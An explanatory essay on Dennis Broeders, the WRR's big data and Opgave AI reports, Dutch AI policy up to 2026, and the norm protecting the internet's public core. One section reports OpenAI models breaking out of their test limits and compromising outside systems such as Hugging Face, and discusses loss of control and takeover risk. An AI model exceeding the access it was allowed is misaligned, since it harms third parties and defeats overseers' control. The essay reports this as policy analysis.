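# Dennis Broeders, the Dutch view of AI as a system technology, and international technology governance

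## Broeders's career, his big data work and the authorship of the Dutch AI report

Dennis Broeders is professor of global security and technology at Leiden University. He studies how governments use digital technology and which rules should bind them. His early work dealt with the Dutch state and Europe's borders, and his later work with relations between states. Before Leiden he worked at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, after its Dutch name), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. In 2021 the WRR published *Opgave AI*, by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, which called artificial intelligence a "system technology" comparable to electricity. The report builds in part on work Broeders had helped produce, though he did not write it.

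Broeders's early work was on migration. The publication list on his Leiden University staff profile, *Dennis Broeders*, starts in 2007 with articles on EU databases and the surveillance of irregular migrants. He coordinated projects at the WRR, and until 1 November 2018 he also held an endowed chair in technology and society at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Leiden then recruited him from the WRR to lead The Hague Program for Cyber Norms, he recalled in the university's interview *Broeders wants to establish a centre of excellence for Emerging Technology*. A cyber norm is a shared, usually non-binding expectation of how states should behave in cyberspace. The university gives no date for the move, but he most likely left the WRR between January 2017, when it published a policy brief under his name, and 2019, when The Hague Program published papers under his name. He has held his present chair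 since 1 January 2021, and he also coordinates EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy.

### The WRR and the force of its advice

The WRR began provisionally in 1972, and a law of 1976 made it permanent. Under that law, the Council's task is to give the government scientific information on developments that may affect society in the long run, to warn in good time of contradictions and bottlenecks, and to set out alternative policies. It chooses its own work programme after consulting the prime minister, but the government can also ask for advice, as it did on big data and later on AI.

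A project group of Council members and staff writes each report. For the big data report, the group read the international literature, commissioned background studies and talked to people at ministries, regulators, the police, the intelligence services, universities and companies. The Council publishes the advice as its own view, not that of the staff who drafted it.

Nobody has to follow that advice, but under its founding law the WRR expects a reply from the cabinet. The government asked the WRR about big data on 26 May 2014, and the WRR presented its report on 28 April 2016. The reply, the Dutch Ministry of Security and Justice's *Brief van de minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2016), followed on 11 November. The Dutch government later told parliament about its progress on the action points in that reply. The WRR also took its argument directly to parliament in notes for two round-table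 meetings, one on a bill on the intelligence services (WRR, 2016) and the other on data analysis at the tax authority (WRR, 2017).

### Regulating what happens after collection

Broeders had already worked with Corien Prins and three others on the WRR's *iGovernment* (2011), a report on the digitisation of government. The big data project was narrower, covering the police and the courts, the intelligence services, and the agencies that fight fraud. Ernst Hirsch Ballin, a Council member, chaired it and Broeders coordinated it. It led to the WRR report *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving* ("Big Data in a free and safe society"). The six people who wrote the report, Broeders, Erik Schrijvers, Bart van der Sloot, Rosamunde van Brakel, Josta de Hoog and Hirsch Ballin, turned its argument into a journal article, *Big Data and security policies* (2017). *Big Data and Security Policies*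 (2017), a policy brief by Broeders, Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin, is a longer English version.

They offer no new definition of big data. Instead they describe a process in three phases:

- **Collection.** Agencies gather and link large amounts of varied data, some of it unstructured.
- **Analysis.** Software searches the data for patterns without a prior hypothesis, so it finds correlations and not causes.
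- **Use.** Officials apply a conclusion about a group to one person or object, often in a different field from the one the data came from.

Most Dutch security agencies had not gone that far in 2016. The anti-fraud partnership iCOV, for example, mapped the assets and networks of people its members already suspected. It was considering whether to build profiles and use them to pick out suspects from its databases. Broeders and colleagues place the threshold of big data at this move from investigating known suspects to using data to identify new ones.

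European data protection law focuses on the first phase. Purpose limitation lets an agency collect and store data only for a clear purpose. Data minimisation lets it collect no more than that purpose requires, and obliges it to delete the data afterwards. Big data projects conflict with these principles because much of their value lies in reusing data gathered for another reason, and often nobody knows which data will be useful until after the analysis. Broeders and his co-authors did not call for stricter enforcement of the two principles, because they thought this would add more law to the phase that already had the most and would prevent much of the benefit. They also doubted that purpose limitation would hold, given the pressure in business and government to share data.

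The legal distinction between personal and other data was also weakening. The WRR cited research on mobile phone records in which four points in time and place were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a supposedly anonymous sample.

The choices that most affect who falls under suspicion come later, when analysts select the algorithm, the sources and the categories, and decide how much weight each item gets. At that point, bias in old records can lead to unequal treatment of a whole group. The other danger is error. Pattern recognition works for offences that recur in large numbers, such as financial fraud, but works badly for terrorism, because attacks are few and each is different. For example, a hypothetical profile that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about ten thousand people in a population of ten million, and hardly any of them would be attackers.

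The cabinet disputed the point about terrorism, writing in the annex to its reply that combining large amounts of communications data had exposed hidden networks and led to arrests of possible ISIS operatives in Europe. This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because tracing a network's contacts is a different task from picking an unknown lone attacker out of a population, and the WRR had itself listed mapping criminal networks among the useful applications.

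Broeders and his colleagues proposed a statutory duty of care for the analysis phase. An agency would have to keep its data up to date, and know and correct the bias in them. It could use third-party data only if the third party had obtained them lawfully. Its methods would have to meet scientific standards for statistical research, and the supervisor would have to be able to examine them even where a supplier treats its algorithm as a trade secret. The supervisor is the Dutch data protection authority or, for the secret services, a separate review committee known as the CTIVD. Both would review projects from outside and report to parliament. Broeders and his colleagues wanted both to have more technical staff first, because neither was equipped for the job.

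Large projects would also carry a sunset clause of three to five years. The evaluation at the end would cover whether the project was still needed, whether it had met goals fixed at the start, and what it had delivered in return for infringing people's rights. The clause was proposed because governments tend to let big computer projects run on after it would be better to end them, an observation drawn from *iGovernment*.

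The duties at the stage of use arise because a profile always catches some people it should not and misses others. The authors therefore asked for rules on how much error is admissible and for strict enforcement of the existing ban on fully automated decisions. They wanted the same alertness to cases where an official formally decides but does not dare to depart from the computer's advice. Anyone who acts on an analysis would have to be able to show what the decision rests on, so that citizens do not end up having to prove that they don't belong in a profile. The authors also wanted courts to admit selected cases from civil-rights organisations, since a person whose record is one among millions can rarely show individual harm.

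These proposals are unevenly detailed. They set a term and a test for the sunset clause but give no figure for the admissible margin of error, which determines how many innocent people an agency may trouble. They leave the benchmarks to later rules.

One objection to the scheme is that if lawmakers stop tightening the rules on collection, the state will hold ever more data on people nobody suspects, and every later safeguard will depend on the state's own restraint. The Dutch government noted that the Privacycoalitie, a Dutch privacy alliance, had stressed necessity and purpose limitation in data analysis, meaning that agencies must have a valid reason for including each dataset and may not link files at random.

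The WRR answers that the existing rules on collection stay in force, and that regulating analysis and use is an indispensable condition for not making them heavier. It is therefore not arguing for deregulation. This meets part of the objection but does not deal with harm from collection itself, which the WRR includes in its own list of risks. People who know that the government stores their data may watch what they say, whatever an analyst later does with the file. The proposal also fails if a government leaves the collection rules as they are but is slow to regulate analysis and use. The cabinet agreed in 2016 that the main need was for stronger safeguards after collection. In the same reply, it insisted that lawfully collected data must remain available for reuse, and it found the WRR's reading of purpose limitation too strict.

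### SyRI as an illustration

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") shows how the phases look in practice. The judges who stopped it tested it against the European Convention on Human Rights, not the WRR's scheme, so it is only an illustration. The Hague District Court's ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the system in detail.

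SyRI was used to detect benefit, allowance and tax fraud, as well as breaches of labour law. It grew out of earlier projects, one of which compared welfare recipients' water consumption with their living situation in 65 municipalities. After criticism from the privacy regulator, the authorities developed a way to link files using codes instead of names. From 2014, SyRI had its own legal basis.

In the collection phase, municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and the labour inspectorate supplied files they already held. The rules allowed seventeen categories of data, among them work, taxes, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance status. The list was closed, yet the court found it hard to imagine personal data that would fall outside it. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had objected in nearly the same terms in 2014. Each body judged whether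 its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent party reviewed the combined files beforehand.

A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau linked the files, replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes, and ran the result against a risk model. The model assigned points to each indicator, with more points for those less likely to occur, and a score that reached a preset threshold produced a potential hit. Examples from the legislative history include a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, and benefit claimants who lived together but had separate registered addresses. The foundation then decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved investigation.

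The state kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or tell whether the model had become biased against poorer people or people with a migration background. They took that risk seriously, and the state confirmed at the hearing that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

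At the stage of use, the minister issued a risk report, a notice that a person or company deserved investigation. An agency had to investigate before it could impose a sanction. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report, which could stay in a register for two years, and anyone who wanted to know had to ask. The Hague District Court held that a risk report by itself had a significant effect on private life.

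In 2016 the Dutch government had presented SyRI as a good example of a system in which the law governed the analysis and use of data as well as its collection. The SyRI rules set conditions for starting a project, specified who could run an analysis and how long the results could be kept, and included a duty to investigate. So both the government and the WRR could claim to be regulating analysis and use. But the SyRI rules didn't require an independent check beforehand on whether the model was sound, which is the kind of scrutiny the WRR's external review was meant to provide.

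The ruling of 5 February 2020 only partly supports the WRR's emphasis. The judges accepted fraud detection as a legitimate aim and did not reject risk profiles as such. They found the legislation insufficiently transparent and verifiable, which is a fault in the later phases. But they also relied on purpose limitation and data minimisation, because so much data qualified for processing and nobody independent reviewed the whole. According to the WRR, big data had put these collection-phase principles under pressure. Because the judges still relied on them, the ruling strengthens the objection to shifting attention away from them.

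The judges did not rule out secrecy entirely, but they wrote that without insight into the model, the law would at least need further safeguards to compensate. An expert supervisor with full access might have been one such safeguard, though the court did not have to decide that.

### Who wrote *Opgave AI*

The WRR sent *Opgave AI* to the prime minister on 5 November 2021, when Broeders already held his Leiden chair. He is not among the six authors named in the colophon: Corien Prins, Haroon Sheikh, Erik Schrijvers, Eline de Jong, Monique Steijns and Mark Bovens. His name is also missing from the foreword, where Prins and colleagues thank a former staff member, a trainee, several interns, two colleagues who helped think the project through at the start, the writers of five background papers, and the outside experts who read drafts. He is not in the list of more than 170 people consulted or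 among the authors in the bibliography.

Broeders is connected to *Opgave AI* through the WRR and through colleagues. *Opgave AI* cites the WRR's reports of 2011, 2015 and 2016, on government digitisation, the public core of the internet and big data, and Broeders worked on all three. He had written *iGovernment* with Prins and the big data report with Schrijvers. Hirsch Ballin, who had chaired the big data project, contributed a background paper on human rights to *Opgave AI*. The claim that AI is a system technology should be attributed to the WRR and the six people who wrote the report.

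## AI as a system technology: the WRR's argument and the Dutch response

The Dutch government asked the WRR for advice on AI on 11 June 2018 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2021). It asked how AI affects public values and whether the government has the right instruments to deal with it, two questions that Prins and colleagues repeated in slides for members of parliament. The WRR answered the second question at length but did not accept the premise of the first. It argued that nobody can say in advance which values AI will affect, because AI is the same kind of technology as the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer.

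### What the term means

The WRR calls these "system technologies" and says they have three properties. People use them almost everywhere, they keep becoming cheaper and more efficient as they improve, and they enable complementary innovations, which are inventions in other fields that build on them.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the same three properties to define a "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 journal article. The WRR agrees that AI fits their definition, although it concedes that in 2021 AI was too young to prove the third property, for which it relies on consultancies' forecasts. It chose a different term because economists mostly try to measure how such technologies affect growth, and argue over how many there have been, while the WRR was more interested in how they change a society. "System" has two senses here. The technology consists of many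 parts, as electricity needs generators and cables and AI needs data and chips. It also alters the systems around it, such as the way people work and travel. The new term therefore draws attention to embedding, the long process in which a society and a technology adapt to each other, but it doesn't provide a new test of which technologies qualify.

The car is the WRR's favourite example. People first called it a horseless carriage, and many expected it to clean up cities that were full of horse dung. It did, but it also caused pollution of its own. Nobody could have foreseen all the measures that would make it acceptable, such as number plates, driving tests, insurance, seat belts and airbags. Governments added them over decades as problems emerged, and they are still adding more. In the meantime, pedestrians, cyclists and people who could not afford a car lost part of the road. The car also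 needed petrol stations and a road network, and the Dutch state set up agencies to register vehicles and examine drivers.

The WRR draws general patterns from such histories, though it says that history does not always repeat itself. It finds that embedding a technology in society takes decades, even when the technology spreads quickly, and that the government's role grows over that time. Regulation often helps a technology succeed, because people are more willing to get into a car that has passed an inspection. One weakness of the method is that its four main cases are all technologies that societies successfully embedded. The WRR also looked at genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, but studying mostly successes tends to make patient adjustment look effective.

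The same histories explain why the WRR would not list the values at stake. Electric light reduced deaths from house fires, many of them caused by oil lamps, though nobody had introduced it for that purpose. Running water was a measure against disease, but it also spared women the work of fetching water. Prins and colleagues write that AI will affect safety, health, autonomy, civil rights and the rule of law, but largely in ways that nobody can yet foresee. A list drawn up in 2021 would mostly have recorded that year's controversies. The WRR instead set out five tasks that, in its view, every society faces with a system technology, and made two recommendations for each.

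### Five tasks, ten recommendations

Demystification concerns what AI is. Inflated hopes lead to careless use and then disappointment, while too much fear leads people to reject something useful. The WRR saw both reactions in the Dutch government. Early in the pandemic, the government announced a coronavirus tracing app before anyone had asked what the app would contribute. Then, after SyRI and a scandal over childcare allowances in which the tax authority had misused data, it grew wary of algorithms in general. The WRR's first recommendation is that the government make learning an explicit goal whenever it uses AI. It should start with small projects, leave room for mistakes, evaluate quickly and only then scale up. The second is to build "AI literacy" among the public, beginning with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms an authority uses. Amsterdam already had a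 register, which describes, for example, the data behind the city's automated parking enforcement and what officials do with the output.

Contextualisation is about how AI will work in practice. A technology often needs an adapted environment, as the car needed roads, and self-driving vehicles might need special road markings or their own zones. The government cannot adapt everything, so the WRR's third recommendation is a national "AI identity", a choice of domains to concentrate on, such as agriculture, logistics or healthcare. The fourth concerns the people who use AI. Anyone accustomed to an algorithm being right tends to stop checking it, and the human "in the loop" is then responsible in name only. Dutch police software once sent officers to prevent car theft in public parks where cars are not allowed, on the reasoning that cars disappear where people gather. The WRR proposed training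 and certificates, perhaps an "AI licence", for people who work with AI or are responsible for its use. Others would not need one, just as only electricians need a certificate to work with electricity.

The WRR's third task, engagement, concerns who should be involved. Large companies and governments are usually the first to use a new technology, so at first it strengthens those who are already powerful. Trade unions, patients' groups and tenants' associations know a great deal about the people AI may harm, but often little about AI. The fifth recommendation is to strengthen these groups with grants and training, and to consult them early. The sixth is to organise feedback to developers from the users of a system and the people it affects. This is difficult. When a recruitment algorithm rejects good candidates, for example, its developers don't find out, because nobody sees how those candidates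 would have done in the job. The WRR wanted to make feedback compulsory for government applications.

On regulation, the WRR asks what rules are necessary and criticises lawmakers for responding to one incident at a time. Governments once had to decide whether electricity cables should run above or below ground, and AI will raise similar questions about what the WRR calls the digital living environment. The seventh recommendation is therefore a broad legislative agenda, modelled on Dutch land-use planning and a 1998 policy paper about law for the internet. The eighth is to use legislation against mass surveillance, the public sector's dependence on private companies and the concentration of power in a few technology firms. In 2016 the WRR had shifted attention from the collection of data to its use, but now it also wanted to halt the largely unfocused collection.

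Positioning, the last task, concerns the Netherlands' place in the world. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, the WRR argues for cooperation rather than an AI race in which one country's gain is another's loss. The ninth recommendation is an "AI diplomacy" of joint research, technical standards and common rules, mainly within the EU but also with countries such as Canada, South Korea and Singapore. The tenth is to build the knowledge needed to defend the country, including against information warfare and trade in the tools of "digital dictatorship", such as surveillance cameras with facial recognition.

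### A coordination centre before a ministry

By 2021 others had proposed a Dutch ministry for digitalisation and a supervisory body for algorithms. The WRR called both premature because it was not clear what they would add, they could overlap with existing bodies, and setting them up would take a lot of time and money. A central authority that decided which algorithms are permissible would also have to know the rules and practices of fields as different as healthcare and defence, which the WRR thought nearly impossible. It did not rule out that either body might prove useful later.

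The WRR's eleventh and final recommendation was an AI coordination centre. The centre would bring government organisations together, serve as a contact point for the EU and help carry out the other recommendations. It might also publish an annual monitor of AI in the Netherlands for parliament to review. The centre would be independent but fall under one or more ministries. At first it would have no power to make policy, so the WRR also wanted a ministerial subcommittee that could act quickly on the centre's findings. Without the subcommittee, the centre could inform ministers but would have no fixed place where they had to make decisions.

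### The cabinet's reply

A new cabinet replied on 7 October 2022 and accepted that AI is a system technology with a fundamental effect on the economy and society (Dutch cabinet, 2022). It went through the recommendations one by one in an annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*.

| WRR recommendation | Result | Cabinet's reply in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning in government | Adopted | Agreed to start small, and listed courses and programmes already under way |
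| 2. AI literacy and registers | Adopted | Promised a register, eventually compulsory by law, and €2 million a year for digital skills |
| 3. National AI identity | Dropped as a choice of domains | Preferred knowledge useful to many sectors, with "human-centred AI" as the core value |
| 4. Training and certification | Changed | Relied on the coming EU rules on competent human oversight |
| 5. Stronger civil society | Partly adopted | Pointed mainly to existing partnerships and training |
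| 6. Feedback | Adopted in principle | Relied on EU rules for high-risk systems and a guideline for government algorithms |
| 7. Broad legislative agenda | Dropped | Saw no point in broad choices in advance about how to regulate |
| 8. Laws on surveillance and market power | Changed | Shared the diagnosis but regarded the EU as the most effective level |
| 9. AI diplomacy | Adopted | Chose the EU as its main framework |
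| 10. Defence against information threats | Partly adopted | Cited export controls and investment screening, and made no promises about the annual cybersecurity assessment |
| 11. Coordination centre and subcommittee | Changed | Relied on a new committee of senior officials |

The cabinet agreed most readily where work was already under way. Even the register, the most visible result, was not really the WRR's achievement, because Parliament had called for one in January 2021, ten months before the report, and the government had listed it among its ambitions that September.

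The cabinet mostly declined the WRR's requests to commit itself in advance. It would not choose domains because AI is so widely applicable, using the WRR's own premise to reject its recommendation. It also would not draw up the broad legislative agenda, because the right instrument depends on the context and because it thought the constitution, human rights treaties and data protection law already offered a firm foundation. The cabinet's position has some merit, since a government that plans its legislation early may regulate the wrong things if the effects of AI are as unpredictable as the WRR claims. The WRR had foreseen this difficulty and described legislation as a long and partly uncertain process. But it worried that if a government waits for certainty, companies will already have settled how society uses AI.

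The committee of officials, which started in the summer of 2022, brings together directors-general from nearly all ministries and advises the existing ministerial subcommittees. The cabinet promised to support it with regular meetings on AI between all ministries and a running overview of research and policy. These arrangements cover much of the coordination the WRR had in mind, but without an independent centre or a new subcommittee of ministers. The cabinet did have its first state secretary for digitalisation, who was responsible for the main lines of policy. A committee of the lower house debated the reply with her and the economics minister on 25 January 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023).

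The Dutch cabinet moved faster on supervision than the WRR had advised. It promised an algorithm supervisor during 2023, and the data protection authority, the AP, took on the task.

### Supervision and policy in 2026

The AI Act, an EU law that sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, covers most of what the cabinet left to Europe. Monterie (2026) reports in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* that the European Commission began enforcing the act, along with new transparency requirements, on 2 August 2026. According to Conventus Law, the Dutch draft implementing act adds no national requirements and mostly assigns supervision to regulators that already oversee the relevant sector or product.

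The cabinet chose ten market regulators. The Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), a government letter to the lower house, sets out the plan. The AP would supervise banned forms of AI, the transparency rules and many high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, policing and asylum. The RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, would be the central contact point. The financial regulator AFM and the central bank DNB would supervise financial institutions. The European Commission is responsible for general-purpose AI models, which have many different uses.

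This is close to the WRR's view that no single body could know enough about every field, although the AP would still need to know about many of them. It also creates predictable disputes over who supervises what. In its *uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiele intelligentie* (2026), the AFM supported much of the draft but objected that its division of powers with DNB would hinder effective supervision. In November, two members of parliament, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026), proposed an inventory of what supervision of the AI Act requires in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig*. Meanwhile, the Commission had proposed applying the high-risk provisions later than planned, according to a government assessment sent to the Tweede Kamer, and the Dutch government intended to include later changes in its bill where it could.

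Broader policy still lacks a budget to match its ambitions. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises the new vision on AI that the cabinet published on 6 November 2026. The vision names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as partners alongside the other EU states, much as the WRR had suggested. In 2022 the cabinet listed the United States among the like-minded countries with which it wanted to strengthen European autonomy. It now speaks of "stable and predictable relations" with both the US and China, though it has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chips and computing power. The only amount in the vision is €120 million for a European AI project, which the government had already set aside in September. Laurens Dassen, leader of the opposition party Volt, called the plan a toothless tiger. Plans for computing power and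 data centres are to follow in early 2027.

The cabinet is also considering an AI safety institute on the British model, and an advisory report is due in December. Prime minister Rob Jetten had already backed one in September, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). The WRR did not propose such a body in any of its eleven recommendations, perhaps partly because of its view of extreme risk.

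### Does the comparison with earlier technologies hold?

The WRR lists as a myth the idea that AI could match or exceed all human abilities and even turn against humanity. It compares this to early fears about electricity, which people associated with Frankenstein's monster and electrocution. The WRR's concern is reasonable, because a public debate about rebellious machines can crowd out questions about a benefits algorithm that is harming people today. The WRR also rejects the opposite myth, that AI is rational and objective.

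AI differs from the steam engine, the car and electricity in a way that bears directly on this fear, because those technologies do not choose their own course or look for ways around safety controls. The WRR's own definition of AI, taken from an EU expert group, includes acting with some degree of autonomy to achieve goals. The WRR raises questions of control and liability when it discusses autonomy in self-driving cars and automatic traffic fines, but it does not ask whether autonomy might weaken the comparison with earlier technologies as a whole.

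The Dutch senator Nicolaï (2026) questioned the government about incidents at the American company OpenAI. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had broken through the limits set for them and compromised other parties' systems. One incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No hostile state or criminal had directed the models, so Nicolaï asked whether Dutch security law covers such a case at all.

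AI has also begun to help build its successors. Anthropic, another American AI company, estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. This breaks less sharply with history than the first difference, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers, although those computers did not lead the research.

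The WRR's argument also contains a tension. The council warns that people always underestimate a new system technology because they picture it as an improved version of something familiar, like a carriage without a horse. If so, the lack of a historical precedent is little reason to dismiss an outcome. History could still be evidence against particular predictions, such as a date by which machines will take over, but the WRR calls the whole idea of a takeover a myth.

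The best reply is that extreme outcomes depend on far more than a model's ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from adoption, which moves at the pace of people and institutions and is slowest where errors could do serious harm. They also reject the idea that a more capable system must end up with more power, because people decide what it may do and can limit, monitor and audit it. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than base policy on superintelligence arriving. On this view, the OpenAI incidents call for better containment and oversight, and the WRR's long process of adjustment remains the right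 model.

This reply works well against the idea that a clever model will transform society overnight. It also fits the incidents, since breaking out of a test is far short of taking control of a country. It is weaker on the risks that arise inside AI companies. The models in Nicolaï's example affected outsiders during a test, before any hospital or ministry had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. If AI also speeds up research, regulators will have less time to learn between one generation of models and the next. In the car example, governments could learn from accidents because each one left society intact and able to change the rules. They cannot rely on that method for a failure too large to recover from, however unlikely.

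The WRR's framework still offers a sensible way to deal with AI in schools, hospitals and government offices, but it should have treated loss of control as an uncertain risk and asked who should test for it, instead of classing it as a myth. Dutch policy has been moving that way. In a letter on AI in foreign policy, the government described a race between the United States and China in which the goal might be artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything people can (Tweede Kamer, 2025). It later said that far-reaching autonomy in AI models may create systemic risks, which their developers must identify and reduce (Tweede Kamer, 2026). In December 2024, however, the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had concluded that AI taking control of people was not a threat to national security for the time being, and had called the chance of it very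 small. On 25 September 2026 Nicolaï asked the government whether that judgement still stood.

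## Protecting the internet's public core and agreeing rules for states in cyberspace

Six years before *Opgave AI*, the WRR advised the Dutch government to make the internet a priority of its foreign policy. Broeders headed the project team, and his book *The public core of the Internet* (2015) adapts the advice for readers outside the Netherlands. He argues that everyone depends on certain parts of the internet, and that no government should tamper with them for its own ends. The idea has since entered EU law and UN reports, though in a weaker form than he proposed.

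### What the core is and why states should leave it alone

Loading a web page depends on several protocols. The domain name system (DNS) looks up the numeric address for the site's name. The TCP/IP protocols split the data into packets and label each one with the addresses of the sender and receiver. Networks use routing protocols, chiefly the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), to share which addresses they can reach, so that packets can be sent on to their destination. Broeders counts these protocols as part of the public core because the whole internet becomes unreliable if they fail.

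He also includes the physical infrastructure that carries the data. He leaves out what people do online, as well as protocols the internet could do without, such as the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent. Some standards and organisations fall in between, and he admits that the exact boundary is hard to determine. Nine years later, *Core concerns* (Broeders and Sukumar, 2024) described the core by its functions: routing, naming, numbering and cryptography. This clarifies what the core does, but not which cables, servers and organisations belong to it.

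Broeders calls the core a global public good because everyone benefits from it and it lasts only if people cooperate to maintain it. Economists usually also require that nobody can be excluded from a public good, and governments can cut people off from the internet, as Egypt's did for several days in 2011. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that damage to the core harms people far beyond the country that caused it.

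Governments are tempted to interfere because they get the benefit while everyone shares the harm. An intelligence agency that plants a weakness in an encryption standard can read more traffic, but so can any criminal who discovers it. Broeders conceded in 2015 that the damage so far had been mostly incidental. He worried about the combined effect of many such acts, since many countries were still building their capabilities and would soon be able to do what only a few powers could then.

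He therefore proposed an international norm that would make the main protocols a neutral zone, closed to governments pursuing national interests. He advised against starting with a treaty, because negotiations among many states often produce only the weakest terms that all of them will accept. Smaller states could instead promote the norm at the UN and in regional organisations. He cited the example of Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons but made the UN proposal that started the process leading to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The norm would not compel anyone, but it could be used to judge any government, even one that had never accepted it.

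Broeders rules out intervention altogether in some places, but only "improper" or "unwarranted" intervention in others. The difference matters because few governments think their own reasons for intervening are unwarranted.

Broeders also wanted governments to stop treating internet security as part of national security. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) try to keep the whole network healthy, and they share information across borders because their technicians trust one another, whereas intelligence agencies and military cyber commands serve one state. When these agencies and commands discover a flaw in widely used software, they may keep it secret to exploit it, which leaves all its users exposed, including their own citizens. Technicians abroad will stop sharing information with a CERT if they come to see it as part of such an organisation. Broeders therefore wanted separate organisations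 to do the two jobs, even when money and skilled staff are short. In 2015 a UN expert group similarly asked states not to harm one another's CERTs or use their own for malicious activity abroad.

The norm needed supporters outside Europe and North America. At a 2012 telecommunications conference in Dubai, Western states were outvoted when they opposed new rules that would have increased state influence over the internet. Broeders saw the best prospects for winning support among "swing states" such as Brazil, India and South Africa, which had not firmly taken either side. He also wanted diplomats to deal directly with large internet companies and access providers, and to draw on the knowledge of engineers and NGOs.

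### Blocking websites through the core

Two American bills against online piracy, SOPA and PIPA, show what the norm covers. They would have allowed the US government to block infringing sites through the DNS. Engineers objected that people could no longer trust the answers DNS servers give. Pirates could get round a block by typing in a site's numeric address or switching to another DNS server. Blocking one site can also take down others that depend on the same domain, and earlier blocks had accidentally affected tens of thousands of subdomains. Wikipedia and other sites went offline in protest on 18 January 2012, and Congress dropped the bills.

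Broeders's norm would have ruled out such blocking, whatever the merits of copyright law. It would not have stopped the US government from ordering a company to delete the same films from its servers, because deleting them does not interfere with the DNS. It also would not stop a dictatorship from forcing a platform to remove criticism. Broeders regards such censorship as a human rights problem, but not normally as damage to the core. Governments that control what their citizens read can therefore accept the norm more easily, but it gives internet users less protection than it gives the network.

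In 2008, interference with the internet's public core in Pakistan made YouTube unreachable worldwide. The government had ordered YouTube blocked within the country, and Pakistan Telecom carried out the order by changing its routing information. Networks elsewhere adopted the change, and the outage lasted until engineers corrected the error.

### How the norm became narrower

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), an international body with members from inside and outside government, published its own version of the norm in 2017. A year later, France included it in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration that governments, companies and other organisations can sign. The EU and two UN groups on state behaviour in cyberspace, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), later produced their own wording.

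| Text | Who should act | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Broeders, 2015 | Governments | Do not interfere with the core for national interests |
| GCSC norm, 2017 | States and non-state actors | Do not intentionally and substantially damage the core's general availability or integrity, or knowingly allow this |
| Paris Call, 2018 | Signatories | Prevent intentional and substantial damage of this kind |
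| EU Cybersecurity Act, 2019 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Support the security of the core |
| OEWG report, 2021 | UN member states | Protect critical infrastructure and endeavour to ensure the internet's general availability and integrity |
| GGE report, 2021 | UN member states | Protect critical infrastructure, including technical infrastructure that serves several states and is essential to the internet |

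The GCSC widened the norm by applying it to non-state actors, but it also set a much higher threshold for a breach. Pakistan's block would have breached the norm Broeders proposed. It would probably have passed the GCSC's test, because Pakistan did not mean to take YouTube offline abroad and the outage was short. An agency that reroutes traffic to read it without breaking anything might pass too. Broeders and Sukumar explain that the threshold was set in acknowledgement that many states will keep using the core for military and intelligence operations. That concession probably helped the norm spread. By the time they wrote, 81 states had endorsed the Paris Call, including the United States.

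The EU stayed closest to Broeders's description of the core. In recital 23 of its Cybersecurity Act, the EU calls the core a global public good and lists DNS, BGP, IPv6 (the newer version of the Internet Protocol) and the top-level domains, which makes the core easier to delimit. But the recital gives an agency a task, whereas Broeders wanted governments to hold back. In 2022 the EU also urged its member states to adopt policies that protect the core, including undersea cables where relevant.

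The UN groups left the phrase "public core" out of the relevant passages of their 2021 reports. They dealt with the subject under critical infrastructure, and governments insist on deciding for themselves what counts as critical. This gives each state a large say over an area that the norm had originally placed off limits to states. Broeders and Sukumar still consider the reports an important first step, because both groups recognised that protecting this infrastructure is a shared concern.

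Because the core is vaguely defined, opponents of the original idea can also adopt its language. In a 2021 proposal to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Russia argued that states must guarantee the stability and integrity of the public core. It wanted to transfer the administration of critical internet resources to an intergovernmental system, although Broeders had coined the term "public core" to keep governments out. Chinese scholars have similarly tied the core to the security of the state. Broeders and Sukumar compare such proposals to a Trojan horse and warn that the effort to protect the core could backfire if it invites states to interfere.

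### The GGE, the OEWG and their successor

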